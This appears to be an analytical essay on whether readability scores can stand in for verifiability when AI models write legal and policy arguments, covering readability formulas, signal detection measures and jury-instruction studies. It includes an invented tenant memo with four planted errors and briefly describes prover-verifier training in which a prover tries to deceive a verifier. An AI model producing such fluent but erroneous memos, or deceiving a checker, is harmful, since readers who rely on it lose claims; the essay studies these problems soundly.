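# Can readability stand in for verifiability in AI-written legal and policy arguments?

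## The substitution argument and the terms it depends on

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write legal memos, court filings, draft judgments and policy papers. Their use is already common in American litigation. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that detectors flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

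A grader can check a sum against the known answer, which researchers call the ground truth, or run a computer program against tests. A memo on whether a tenant may still sue usually has no ground truth, and lawyers often disagree about what it would be because, as Williams notes, the correct answer depends on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's goals. Readability is much easier to measure. A few lines of code can calculate a school grade level from word and sentence lengths, for a million memos overnight. Developers may therefore be tempted to measure readability instead of correctness, rewarding models for readable arguments and relying on readers to find any errors.

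That arrangement puts the burden on whoever receives the memo and has to decide whether to rely on it. A New York court policy in force since June 2026 offers judges a model rule that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it. Where a judge adopts the rule, it also applies to people without a lawyer. Using AI often helps. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), upper-level law students worked with one of two AI tools from 2024 or with no AI. Students with a tool did better work, and their productivity rose on five of six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. In a trial with about 100 students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, revising with AI often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse.

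Courts keep finding filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports one public tracker's count of 2,203 such court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. Good prose does not protect readers from such errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested 2025 AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1 wrote judgments that were nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, but no model produced one that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions. The paper warns of a "false sense of legal correctness" in readers who are not experts.

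### A memo with four planted errors

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has written a memo for a tenant who wants a deposit back. The statute and court case in the memo are also hypothetical, but both exist within the example.

> The claim for the deposit is in time. The tenancy ended on 31 March 2023. On 14 April the landlord sent a list of deductions and kept the whole sum. The landlord had 30 days from the end of the tenancy to repay, so the deposit fell due on 30 April 2023. Under section 8 of the Tenancy Deposits Act, a tenant "may sue within three years of the day the deposit falls due". The three years end on 30 June 2026, and the tenant filed on 15 May 2026. In *Hale v. Orme* the court also held that the clock stops while landlord and tenant negotiate, as these two did for some months.

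The memo is easy to read but wrong in four places. When researchers put such mistakes into a text to count how many a reader finds, they call them planted errors.

A careful reader can catch one of the errors from the memo alone by checking the arithmetic. Three years from 30 April 2023 is 30 April 2026, so on the memo's own facts the tenant filed 15 days late.

The quotation from section 8 is also false. The Act gives three years from the end of the tenancy, and a reader can't detect the change from the page alone. To catch it, the reader has to open the Act, which takes a few minutes. The look-up cost of the claim is this time plus whatever access the reader needs.

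*Hale v. Orme* is harder to check. The case is real, but the two sides had signed an agreement to suspend the deadline, and the court only enforced that agreement. To discover this, someone has to find and read the judgment, which a tenant without a legal database may be unable to do. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen this kind of error in the AI assistants of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases. The text sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not support the stated principle.

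The most serious error is that the output doesn't mention that, under the Act, the time limit drops to one year once the landlord has sent a list of deductions. The claim therefore expired on 14 April 2024, two years before the tenant filed. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the output, from errors of omission, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work. A housing lawyer might notice the omission on reading the words "list of deductions", but only because they already know the rule.

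The errors also mask one another. A reader who catches the date error finds that the claim is 15 days late, but then remembers that the clock supposedly stopped for some months of negotiation and still accepts the memo's answer.

### The argument in four premises

The case for letting readability stand in for a check on correctness needs four premises:

1. A readability score tracks how well readers understand a text.
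2. Readers who understand a text better catch more of its errors.
3. Both links survive when developers train a model to raise the score.
4. Reading the text is enough to catch the errors that matter.

The argument is plausible. Catching errors requires some comprehension, since nobody can notice a contradiction between two sentences without understanding both. People also often act on premise 1. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of plain-language cookie banners, presents readability formulas as a way to assess how understandable a text is. One tool it describes classifies a text as comprehensible if it scores between 60 and 100.

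Even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, they don't establish that more readable text makes errors easier to detect. Both are claims about correlation, and two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. Suppose that readability scores correlate with comprehension at 0.6, and comprehension with error detection at 0.6. Both would be respectable findings, but the correlation between readability scores and error detection could still lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.72. A negative correlation is also plausible, because short, familiar sentences might make readers much less vigilant while only slightly improving their understanding of a memo.

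Premise 3 concerns what happens when a model is rewarded for readability. A model rewarded for short sentences can shorten them without thinking more clearly, though the two may go together among human writers. It can also leave out whatever is hard to put simply, which often includes legal exceptions. Adding the missing rule to the deposit memo would take a conditional clause and probably worsen the memo's readability score.

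The memo is a counterexample to premise 4 by construction, since three of its four errors are not visible in its text. How often real AI-written memos make each kind of error is an empirical question.

### The terms, and where they come apart

Much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between words that sound alike. A *readability score* is a number that a program computes from the text alone. *Comprehension* is what readers can correctly recall, answer or do after reading, as a test measures it. Consider the sentence "Time runs from breach." It has four words of one syllable each, and a formula that counts syllables and sentence length will rate it as very easy. Ask a tenant on what day the deadline falls, and the tenant will have no idea. The mismatch also runs the other way. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, discuss a summary of a medical paper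 that readers rated 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The likely culprit is vocabulary such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which the summary explains in everyday words. (A rating is weaker evidence than a comprehension test, but an explained term is plainly easier to understand than an unexplained one, and the formulas have no way to register the explanation.)

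*Plain language* means writing and layout that let the intended readers find, understand and use the content. It is broader than a good readability score because it includes headings, order and the choice of what to explain.

*Felt ease* is the reader's sense that a text is easy to process, which psychologists call processing fluency. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, illustrate it with people leaving an exam. Some are cheerful because the questions felt easy and others are gloomy, and both groups are sometimes wrong about how they did. Felt ease and comprehension can therefore occur separately, as with a cheerful student who failed or a gloomy one who passed. People still rely on the feeling because it is right often enough.

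*Error detection* is how well readers tell flawed passages from sound ones, measured by both the flaws they catch and the sound passages they wrongly flag. Readers can miss errors even when felt ease is high. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Readers can also find errors without felt ease, as when an auditor works through a dense table and finds a wrong total.

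*Legibility* is the most troublesome term because researchers use it in two senses. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an explanation legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it so fully that "any possible errors would be spotted". They compare it to the written opinions courts produce to justify their decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a weaker sense, in which an AI agent's decisions are legible if the people they affect can understand them, whether or not those people could find a mistake. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) list both usages and complain about the inconsistency.

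Here "legible" has the strong sense, meaning that a reader can understand the output well enough to spot its errors. In the weak sense, any memo that readers understand is legible by definition, so premise 2 would be accepted without being tested. Roytburg and colleagues give an example of text that is readable but not legible, a reasoning trace that consists of the sentence "the answer is 5". The trace is short and simple, but it gives a reader nothing to check.

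Legibility is a property of the text, whereas error detection is something a particular reader does on a particular occasion. A tired lawyer can miss a wrong date in a legible memo. A specialist who knows the Tenancy Deposits Act by heart can use that knowledge to catch a misquotation in an illegible one.

Kirchner and colleagues define a formal version, *checkability*, for a model that writes solutions (the prover) and a second model that judges them (the verifier). Its first part, completeness, requires that the honest prover always give correct solutions and that the verifier accept them. Its second part, soundness, requires that the verifier reject every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same model family that is trying to deceive it. Kirchner and colleagues trained models towards a relaxed version of this on school mathematics, where the answers are known, at some loss of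 accuracy. The accuracy lost when a model has to be checkable as well as correct is called the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in checkable form.

*Verifiability* depends least on the text. A claim is verifiable if some procedure, inside the text or outside it, would settle whether it is correct. The memo's statement about *Hale v. Orme* is verifiable because a reader can check it against the court's judgment, but the memo alone can't settle it. By contrast, a policy paper might predict how landlords would react to a cap on deposits that no country has tried. Its reasoning may be clear enough that a reader would notice any error, but nobody can settle whether the forecast is correct until somebody tries the cap.

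### Measuring error detection

To test whether readers catch more errors in a plain version of a memo than in a dense one, an experimenter must do more than count the errors they catch, since a reader who flags every sentence catches them all. Williams, writing about reliance on legal AI, asks for both the rate at which reviewers accept correct output and the rate at which they catch incorrect output. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, uses two such rates to measure separately how well reviewers tell correct output from incorrect output and how inclined they are to flag output as wrong.

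The theory assumes that every passage arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Flawed passages arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Let *H* be the share of flawed passages that the reader flags and *F* the share of sound passages that the reader flags. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: *z*(0.50) is 0, and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

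*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

*Sensitivity*, *d′*, is the difference between the average suspicion that flawed passages arouse and the average that sound ones arouse, measured in standard deviations. A reader with *d′* = 0 cannot tell them apart. *Response bias*, *c*, is the position of the reader's threshold for flagging a passage as flawed. A reader with *c* = 0 leans toward neither flagging nor accepting passages, and one with a positive *c* has a high threshold and tends to accept them.

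Here are invented results for the two versions:

| Version | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.253 | −0.842 | about 1.10 | about 0.29 |
| Plain | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.126 | −1.282 | about 1.16 | about 0.70 |

Readers of the plain version tell flawed passages from sound ones about as well as readers of the dense version, but they miss 55% of the errors instead of 40% because they accept more passages of both kinds. Suppose a legal aid office checks ten memos, each with 40 passages, four of them flawed. With the dense version, its reviewers miss 16 of the 40 errors and raise 72 false alarms. With the plain version, they miss 22 errors and raise 36 false alarms. Whether halving the false alarms is worth missing six more errors depends on what those errors are, since a needless look-up takes minutes but a missed deadline can make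 the client lose the whole claim.

If the plain-version readers kept their sensitivity and lowered their threshold to that of the dense-version readers, they would catch about 61% of the errors, with false alarms on about 19% of sound passages, slightly better than the dense-version readers on both counts. This suggests lowering the threshold rather than making memos denser. An experimenter who recorded only *H* would conclude that plain writing makes people worse at finding errors, and might recommend denser memos. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar confusion in factories. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their bias has changed while their sensitivity has not, and a remedy has to suit whichever of the two has changed. The share of AI drafts that a reviewer accepts at first reading, a figure law offices like to collect, is ambiguous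 in the same way. Williams remarks that a high share may mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

*d′* is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of passage. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful, and simple yes-or-no judgments cannot test it, so the gap between 1.10 and 1.16 supports only weak conclusions. The meaning of a liberal bias also depends on which answer counts as "yes". Fort and Shulman study how people judge true and false information, as does *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, and in both studies a liberal bias is a tendency to answer "true". In the table above, "yes" means flagging an error, so the same tendency to believe appears as a positive, conservative *c*.

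The omitted exception is hard to score this way because *H* is a share of flawed passages, and no passage contains the missing rule. An experimenter can count a flag on the three-year limit as a catch, but a reader may flag that sentence for the misquotation without suspecting that an exception exists.

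## What readability scores measure and how well they have been validated

Premise 1 holds that a readability score tracks how well readers understand a text. Most such scores come from one of two formulas. Rudolf Flesch, a reading researcher, published the Reading Ease formula in 1948. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, adapted it for the US Navy into what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

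*Reading Ease* = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

*Grade level* = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Reading Ease and the grade level use the same two averages. Reading Ease mostly falls between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The grade level is supposed to match a year of American schooling, so a lower grade means an easier text.

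Here are two sentences from the deposit memo:

> The claim for the deposit is in time. Under section 8 of the Tenancy Deposits Act, a tenant "may sue within three years of the day the deposit falls due".

They contain 30 words and 42 syllables, counting "8" as one syllable. That makes 15 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word:

*Grade level* = 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59 = 5.85 + 16.52 − 15.59 = 6.78

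*Reading Ease* = 206.835 − 1.015 × 15 − 84.6 × 1.4 = 206.835 − 15.225 − 118.44 = 73.17

A pupil near the end of sixth grade, about twelve years old, should be able to follow the passage. Its score is also well within the 60 to 100 range that one tool for cookie banners treats as comprehensible.

Replacing "may" with "must" turns the permission to sue stated in the passage into an obligation, but the grade level stays at 6.78 and Reading Ease at 73.17 because both words have one syllable. Replacing "three years" with "one year" takes two years off the time limit and also leaves both scores unchanged. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses the memo's conclusion and raises the grade level by 0.04. Reversing the order of the words in each sentence would not change either score.

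None of this refutes premise 1, since nobody designed the formulas to detect legal errors. A crude count could still predict comprehension, just as height predicts shoe size. Tests on readers can show whether it does.

### The texts and readers behind the formulas

To build a readability formula, researchers collect texts of known difficulty and count features such as sentence length. They then use regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best predict difficulty from those counts. The formula's validity is limited by how well the difficulty of the original texts was measured.

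*Readability Studies* (Sirico, 2008) reconstructs how Flesch developed his formulas from the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a 1926 collection of school passages. Each passage had a grade level based on how well schoolchildren answered multiple-choice questions about it. Across 376 passages, the grade correlated with average sentence length at 0.62 and with the number of prefixes and suffixes at 0.60. People found prefixes and suffixes tedious to count, so Flesch later counted syllables instead. His first formula correlated with the graded lessons at 0.74. The simpler 1948 version, Reading Ease, correlated at 0.70, so it accounted for about half the variation in difficulty among passages for children.

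Flesch wanted a measure for adults. In *How to Write Plain English*, he recalls trying formulas based on lists of common words on adult reading matter, without success. But his evidence that his own formula worked for adults was that it ranked magazines in a sensible order, from *True Confessions* up to a journal of political science. *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* objects that Flesch's Reading Ease formula is still based on tests that schoolchildren took nearly a century ago.

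Flesch also knew that counting words leaves out much of reading comprehension. According to Sirico, his 1943 dissertation listed nine components of comprehension and criticized earlier formulas for relying on only one, memory for word meanings. The others included inferring the writer's purpose, following how a passage is organized and drawing its main ideas together. Reading Ease does not directly measure any of these skills, all of which a person needs to judge a legal argument.

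In the Navy study, Kincaid and colleagues gave 531 enlisted adults a standard reading test, which assigned each of them a grade level. They then made cloze tests from 18 passages in Navy training manuals, averaging 170 words, by replacing every fifth word with a blank for the readers to fill in. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the people who read at ninth-grade level filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly.

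That standard is modest because half the readers at a passage's own grade level may fall short of it, so a grade of 6.8 doesn't mean that a typical sixth-grader will understand the text. People can also do well on cloze tests by guessing words from the surrounding text. A tenant could fill in "landlord" and "deposit" throughout the memo without noticing its mistake about the deadline.

Even by this standard, the formula was often wrong about individual passages. Kincaid and colleagues say that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level. In their published results, the new Flesch formula comes that close for just five of the 18 passages and misses by an average of 2.1 grades. It put a passage about fiber rope at grade 11.8 when the readers' results put it at 16.1, and a passage on when to salute at 9.3 when their results put it at 5.8. Most of these readers were recent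 recruits, who presumably knew much more about saluting than about rope. Prior knowledge also affects how hard a legal memo is to read. The same memo may be easy for a housing lawyer and baffling for a tenant, though its score is the same for both.

Across the 18 passages, the correlation between the formula's grades and the tested ones works out at about 0.75. This is fairly high, but it probably overstates the formula's accuracy because the researchers chose its weights to fit the same passages. Even a correlation of 0.75 gives only limited support for substituting readability for verifiability. If readability scores correlate with comprehension at 0.75, they are guaranteed to correlate positively with error detection only if comprehension and error detection correlate at more than about 0.66.

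Defenders of the formulas reply that a score estimates average difficulty and shouldn't be expected to be right about every passage. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, appeals to more than 80 years of research and testing. In the Navy results, the average grade of the 18 passages was 10.7 by the formula and 10.9 by the readers' results. This match is not independent evidence for the defence, because a regression makes the two averages agree on the data used to fit it.

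If a readability formula's errors on different texts are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and an average error of 2.1 grades on single passages would shrink to about 0.2 for the mean of 100 passages. A legal aid office could therefore use average grade levels to compare this year's letters with last year's. But a tenant usually has only one memo, and averaging doesn't help them judge it. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all run in the same direction, as they would if legal vocabulary made every memo harder than its score suggests.

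### Lowering the grade without improving comprehension

Short words and sentences might also correlate with comprehension in existing texts without causing it. People who write short sentences may also take more care over organization, examples and transitions, and this care may be what helps their readers. DuBay takes the opposite view, calling words and sentences "the first causes of reading difficulty". The disagreement matters to a developer who expects raising a model's readability score to improve comprehension.

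Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested how these two factors affect Navy recruits' comprehension. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and wrote three new versions of each. In one, they replaced about a quarter of the content words with more common ones, which lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 10.1. In another, they shortened the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8, which lowered the grade to 7.3. In the third, they made both changes, which lowered it to 5.5.

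In the first of five experiments, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading each passage and then answered them. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%. Simpler sentences had no significant effect, and the weaker readers did slightly worse on the version with both changes than on the original. The second experiment put 571 recruits under severe time pressure. Among the weakest readers, simpler words raised correct answers from 26.0% to 30.7%, but simpler sentences again didn't help. A third experiment used cloze tests, the method behind the Flesch-Kincaid formula, and neither change had a significant effect.

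Duffy and U'Ren called only one result across the five experiments large enough to be practically important. Simpler words helped weaker readers when they had to read a passage and then answer questions without it. Yet of the changes tested, simplifying the vocabulary improved the readability score least, so the size of the improvement in the score did not predict the improvement in comprehension.

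George Klare, a leading authority on readability formulas, explained earlier failures of this kind by suggesting that readers may overcome difficult prose if they are motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time, and that small changes in readability may be too weak to matter. He also advised writers to use familiar words and direct sentences instead of mechanically shortening everything. Duffy and U'Ren designed their experiments with these points in mind. The recruits had little motivation and didn't know the topics, the second experiment gave them little time, and the full rewrite took the passages from well above the weaker readers' level to well below it. The expected improvement still didn't appear.

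The passages were not legal texts, and rigid rules such as a limit of two phrases per sentence may have made the prose choppy. A good editor would probably help readers more, but much of what an editor does, such as reordering material or adding an example, has little effect on the score. The Center for Plain Language's *Research review finds most readability formulas outdated and overrated* reports a similar conclusion from the researcher Karen Schriver. She found that formulas are often unreliable and invalid, and she recommended usability testing, in which the intended readers try to use the document.

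### Readability scores in law

Lawmakers have relied on the formulas anyway. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1979 survey in which two thirds of the American states that required clear writing in consumer regulations specified a readability score. Sirico reports that Arkansas later required insurance policies to score at least 40 on Reading Ease, Connecticut and Florida required 45, and South Carolina capped some credit insurance policies at a seventh-grade level on Flesch-Kincaid.

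A rule that sets a maximum grade level assumes that a text has one score. Sirico tested this assumption on a ten-sentence lease clause about a security deposit. The clause's Flesch-Kincaid grade was 8.24 when calculated by hand, 7.4 in Microsoft Word 2003, and 7.1, 5.2 and 4.7 in three online programs. Under a seventh-grade limit, the clause could pass or fail depending on the software.

As far as Sirico could tell, Word estimated syllables from the number of characters instead of counting them, and Microsoft treated its method as confidential. Versions before 2003 had also capped the grade at 12.0, and their result could change with the position of the cursor. Sirico found no study of consumer documents that had noticed any of these problems, although many had used Word to calculate their scores. (Current versions of Word may behave differently.)

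In legal text, programs often treat the full stop in an abbreviation as the end of a sentence. The memo's sentence about *Hale v. Orme* has 24 words. A program that ends a sentence at "v." will count it as two sentences averaging 12 words, which lowers its grade by 4.7.

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2024), in *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text*, screened 3,566 papers and kept 34 that applied a measure of readability or complexity to legal or regulatory text. These papers used 16 different metrics, most often Flesch-Kincaid. Of the 34 papers, 73.5% dealt with informed consent forms, which patients sign before treatment or a medical study, and four others were about tax law. Evidence from consent forms may not carry over to a memo or a judgment, which has to argue for a conclusion. The review also counts how often researchers use each metric, which does not show whether the metric is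 valid.

The most serious attempt to build a readability formula for legal reasoning comes from Canada, where the Social Security Tribunal had already set a target of grade 9 on Flesch-Kincaid and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal had set one of about grade 6. In *Putting Numbers to Words*, Madden (2025) collected 375 extracts of about 600 words each from court and tribunal decisions published in 2021. Six experts, most with experience in legal aid or on tribunals, rated each extract from 1 to 7 by the education a reader would need to understand it easily. For example, a 3 meant a high school diploma and a 6 meant a law degree.

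Madden measured 1,115 features of the language in 250 of the extracts and selected the six that best predicted the experts' ratings. They include the age at which people usually learn the words, how easily the words call up a mental picture, the share of legal nouns, and the share of three-word phrases that are common in speech. Together the six explained 59% of the variation in the ratings.

Madden then tested the formula on the 125 extracts held back for that purpose. It predicted experienced lawyers' ratings of difficulty much better than Flesch-Kincaid, the formula the tribunals had chosen. The new formula's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.33 for Flesch-Kincaid (about 11% of the variation) and 0.50 for the best of the other general-purpose formulas.

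But the experts were estimating what other people would understand, and no reader took a comprehension test. Madden also asked 18 students in their last year of high school to rate the extracts on a simpler scale. Their ratings put the extracts in a broadly similar order to the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.59), but they judged the text to be easier. On average, the students thought that someone with roughly a high school education could understand it, whereas the experts thought it took at least some post-secondary education and often a degree. Testing readers on the content of the extracts could have shown whether the students had overestimated their own understanding or the experts had underestimated the public's.

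The formula treats a text as harder when its function words, the small words that hold sentences together, are more abstract. "He" and "she" count as fairly concrete, while "because" and "however" are among the most abstract. This is a reasonable way to predict ratings, since passages full of pronouns often tell a story. But it is awkward for legal arguments in particular, which depend on words like "because" and "however" to state their reasons and exceptions. A writer who deleted those words could improve the score while making the argument harder to assess.

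### Language models as judges of readability

Language models can consider more than word and sentence length when judging readability, such as whether a text explains its technical terms. Cachola and colleagues compared eight traditional formulas and five openly available models with human ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, some written by experts and the others by GPT-3. Both the people and the models rated reading ease on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models were told not to use readability formulas.

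Flesch-Kincaid correlated with the human ratings at 0.16. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. All five language models did better, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, but Meta released it in 2024, and current models may well do better.

The Flesch-Kincaid result is very poor, and the two things the formula counts don't fully explain it, since Reading Ease uses the same two averages and reached 0.29. The formulas differ in their weights. Flesch-Kincaid gives sentence length nearly three times as much weight relative to syllables as Reading Ease does. The sample was also small. With 60 summaries, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, while 0.56 is compatible with about 0.36 to 0.71. All the texts were summaries of research, and formulas have less variation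 to detect when texts are similar in difficulty.

A broader study, *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 measures with human judgments or assigned reading levels in five datasets. The table below shows the results for a Flesch grade formula and for Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers asked to sort texts into three levels. The figures are rank correlations (Kendall's tau) without their signs. These are usually lower than ordinary correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the figures from Cachola and colleagues.

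| Texts | Standard of comparison | Flesch grade | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | Level of complexity the writer aimed for | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 literary and factual excerpts | People's choices between pairs of texts | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 | School level chosen by raters | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 117 explanations curated by people | Assigned school level | 0.58 | 0.73 |
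| 2,295 school science explanations | Grade of the pupils they were for | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The language model does best on all five datasets, and the Flesch formula does worst on the summaries of scientific papers, the texts most like professional writing. The formulas' arithmetic also seems to add little, since on four of the datasets some simple count, such as the number of difficult words, did at least as well as the popular formulas. But a classifier that other researchers had trained to rate readability finished last of all 23 measures. Belem and colleagues suspect that it put nearly every text into the same class because nearly all of them were clear and grammatical, as text from current chatbots usually is.

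Belem and colleagues examined the reasons raters gave for their ratings of 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Raters mentioned vocabulary most often, but they also mentioned examples, analogies, and whether a topic belonged to a particular stage of schooling. This helps explain why language models' ratings agree with human ratings more than formula scores do.

Agreement with people's ratings is still the wrong test for premise 1. The standard in both papers was either someone's judgment of how easy a text is or the level its writer intended. Neither paper had readers answer questions about a text or find errors in it. A model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would probably still rate the deposit memo highly despite its four errors.

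In legal writing, such a judge can give a text a lower readability score for including details the reader needs. When Belem and colleagues had Llama rate texts from 0 to 100, it gave lower scores to those containing numbers and named entities, such as "The Barber of Seville". In the deposit memo, these are the dates, the section of the Act and *Hale v. Orme*, and a reader could not check any of the memo's claims without them.

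## What plain-language law reform shows about comprehension

Duffy and U'Ren raised readability scores by shortening words and sentences, but comprehension improved little. Plain-language reformers also define terms, reorder material and add examples, so their rewrites are more likely to support premise 1. In most experiments, clearer legal wording raises comprehension, by anywhere from two or three percentage points to about twenty. But these experiments measure how well people understand what a text says, on the assumption that the text is correct.

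### What reformers count as success

In the 1970s President Nixon called for federal regulations in "layman's terms", and the Plain Writing Act of 2010 told US agencies to write documents that are "clear, concise, well-organized". But research described in the MIT News article *Even lawyers don't like legalese* suggests that legal language has changed very little since Nixon's time.

Reformers who set a measurable goal often choose a readability score. Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, note that New York and Florida require insurance policies to reach a minimum Flesch Reading Ease score. According to *How Understandable Are Adjudicative Decisions?*, the chair of Canada's Social Security Tribunal set a grade 9 readability target for all its decisions, and in 2018 the tribunal began training its decision-makers to write more plainly. Until recently, no Canadian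 court or tribunal had publicly set such a target. A tribunal can meet the target without finding out whether people who lost their claims understand why.

The Consumer Duty set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to test communications before sending them to retail customers. The regulator's guidance says the tests should check that customers can understand the communications and make effective decisions. Firms that test messages to maximize sales are supposed to test understanding to an equivalent standard.

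### Jury instructions

At the end of an American jury trial, the judge tells the jurors what law to apply, usually by reading instructions aloud. Researchers can use these instructions to test how well people understand legal language, because most jurors have no legal training and their answers can be checked against the law.

Jurors often misunderstand jury instructions. Randall (2014), in *Tackling "Legalese"*, traces the evidence to a classic 1979 study by Robert and Veda Charrow, which found the instructions too hard for the average juror. Later research also found this. In one study of former jurors, more than half thought that "a preponderance of the evidence" meant either slow, careful pondering or looking at the exhibits, when it means the greater weight of the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* reports typical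 comprehension of 50% to 70% among mock jurors, depending partly on whether the test asks for a paraphrase or offers multiple choices.

California used to tell jurors, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Since 2003, the official version has been "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." The new sentence makes clear who forgets and removes a double negative. It also lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 13.5 to 6.9, although the average sentence is now more than twice as long. The lower grade matches the common-sense judgment that the new version is easier to understand, as often happens when a good writer replaces bad prose.

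Massachusetts had no plain version of its civil jury instructions, so a team of judges, lawyers and linguists wrote one for six of them. In Randall's first experiments, 29 students listened to the old instructions and another 29 to the new ones, and both groups marked statements about them as true or false. At least 90% of students answered correctly on 30% of the questions with the old wording and on 52% with the new.

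The largest gain was on the instruction about direct and circumstantial evidence, where the average score rose from 61% to 82%. Randall credits much of this to removing four of the old instruction's five passive verbs and both of its undefined terms. But the rewrite also includes a new example, in which a witness who saw the mailman put mail in her box gives direct evidence and one who came home to a full box gives circumstantial evidence. It adds that neither kind of evidence is better than the other. The new version is longer, at 150 words instead of 109, but its average sentence is less than half as long. Because the rewrite made all these changes at once, nobody can tell which of them helped.

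The same team wrote both the questions and the plain versions. If a question asked about something only the plain version explained, the students who heard the old version had to guess.

*How Just Is Justice?* (Randall, 2019) describes larger studies in which some people could also read the instructions as they listened. Among 214 students, plain wording raised the average score only from 84.9% to 87.4%, and the difference was significant on two of the six instructions. The students were practiced at listening to lectures and did well on the old wording, which left little room for improvement. They were also unlike Massachusetts jurors, nearly half of whom have no education beyond high school.

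A second study recruited 389 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site to match the state's jury pool more closely. The table gives their average scores. A person who knows nothing will get about half of a set of true-or-false questions right, so the figures in brackets are estimates of how many answers people knew, assuming they guessed the rest at random.

| | Old wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
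| Listening only | 67% (34%) | 79% (58%) |
| Listening and reading | 80% (60%) | 85% (70%) |

Plain wording helped these people much more than it helped the students, and it raised comprehension of all six instructions. The gain was 12 points for people who only listened, but 5 points for people who had the text in front of them, which is weak evidence by itself (p < 0.1). People who read the old wording did as well as people who only heard the new one, so a court that can't afford a rewrite could get much of the benefit by handing out printed copies of its existing instructions.

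Someone checking an AI-written memo always has the text, so the 5-point gain is the better guide to how much plain wording would help them. Duffy and U'Ren's results fit this pattern, since the one effect they considered large enough to matter appeared when weaker readers had to answer without the passage. Plain wording may help most when people can't reread a sentence, so it may matter more for a juror in a courtroom than for a tenant who has the memo at hand.

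Randall blames passive verbs and legal jargon for the difficulty of the old instructions. The students scored lower on instructions with more of both, with a correlation of −0.7. But with only six instructions, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two hardest instructions may also have been hard for other reasons. For example, the one on the standard of proof had clauses nested four and five deep.

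### When a rewrite changes the rule

The rewritten instruction on the standard of proof is easier to follow, but it may also state a different rule. Under the old version, a claim is proved if the evidence leaves jurors with "an actual belief in the truth of that proposition", even if some doubts remain. The plain version drops this phrase and tells jurors to decide for whichever side has the stronger evidence, "even slightly stronger".

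Suppose the tenant from the deposit memo sues for damage to a bicycle. The tenant's only evidence is a friend's testimony, which a juror thinks is probably false, and the landlord offers none. The tenant loses under the old instruction because the juror doesn't believe the claim, but wins under the closing rule of the plain version, read literally, because weak evidence is stronger than none. An earlier sentence of the plain version does say that the plaintiff "must convince you", so a sensible juror might still reach the right result, and the judges and lawyers on the team presumably thought the two versions equivalent. Still, the plain version leaves room for argument in a case that the old one settles.

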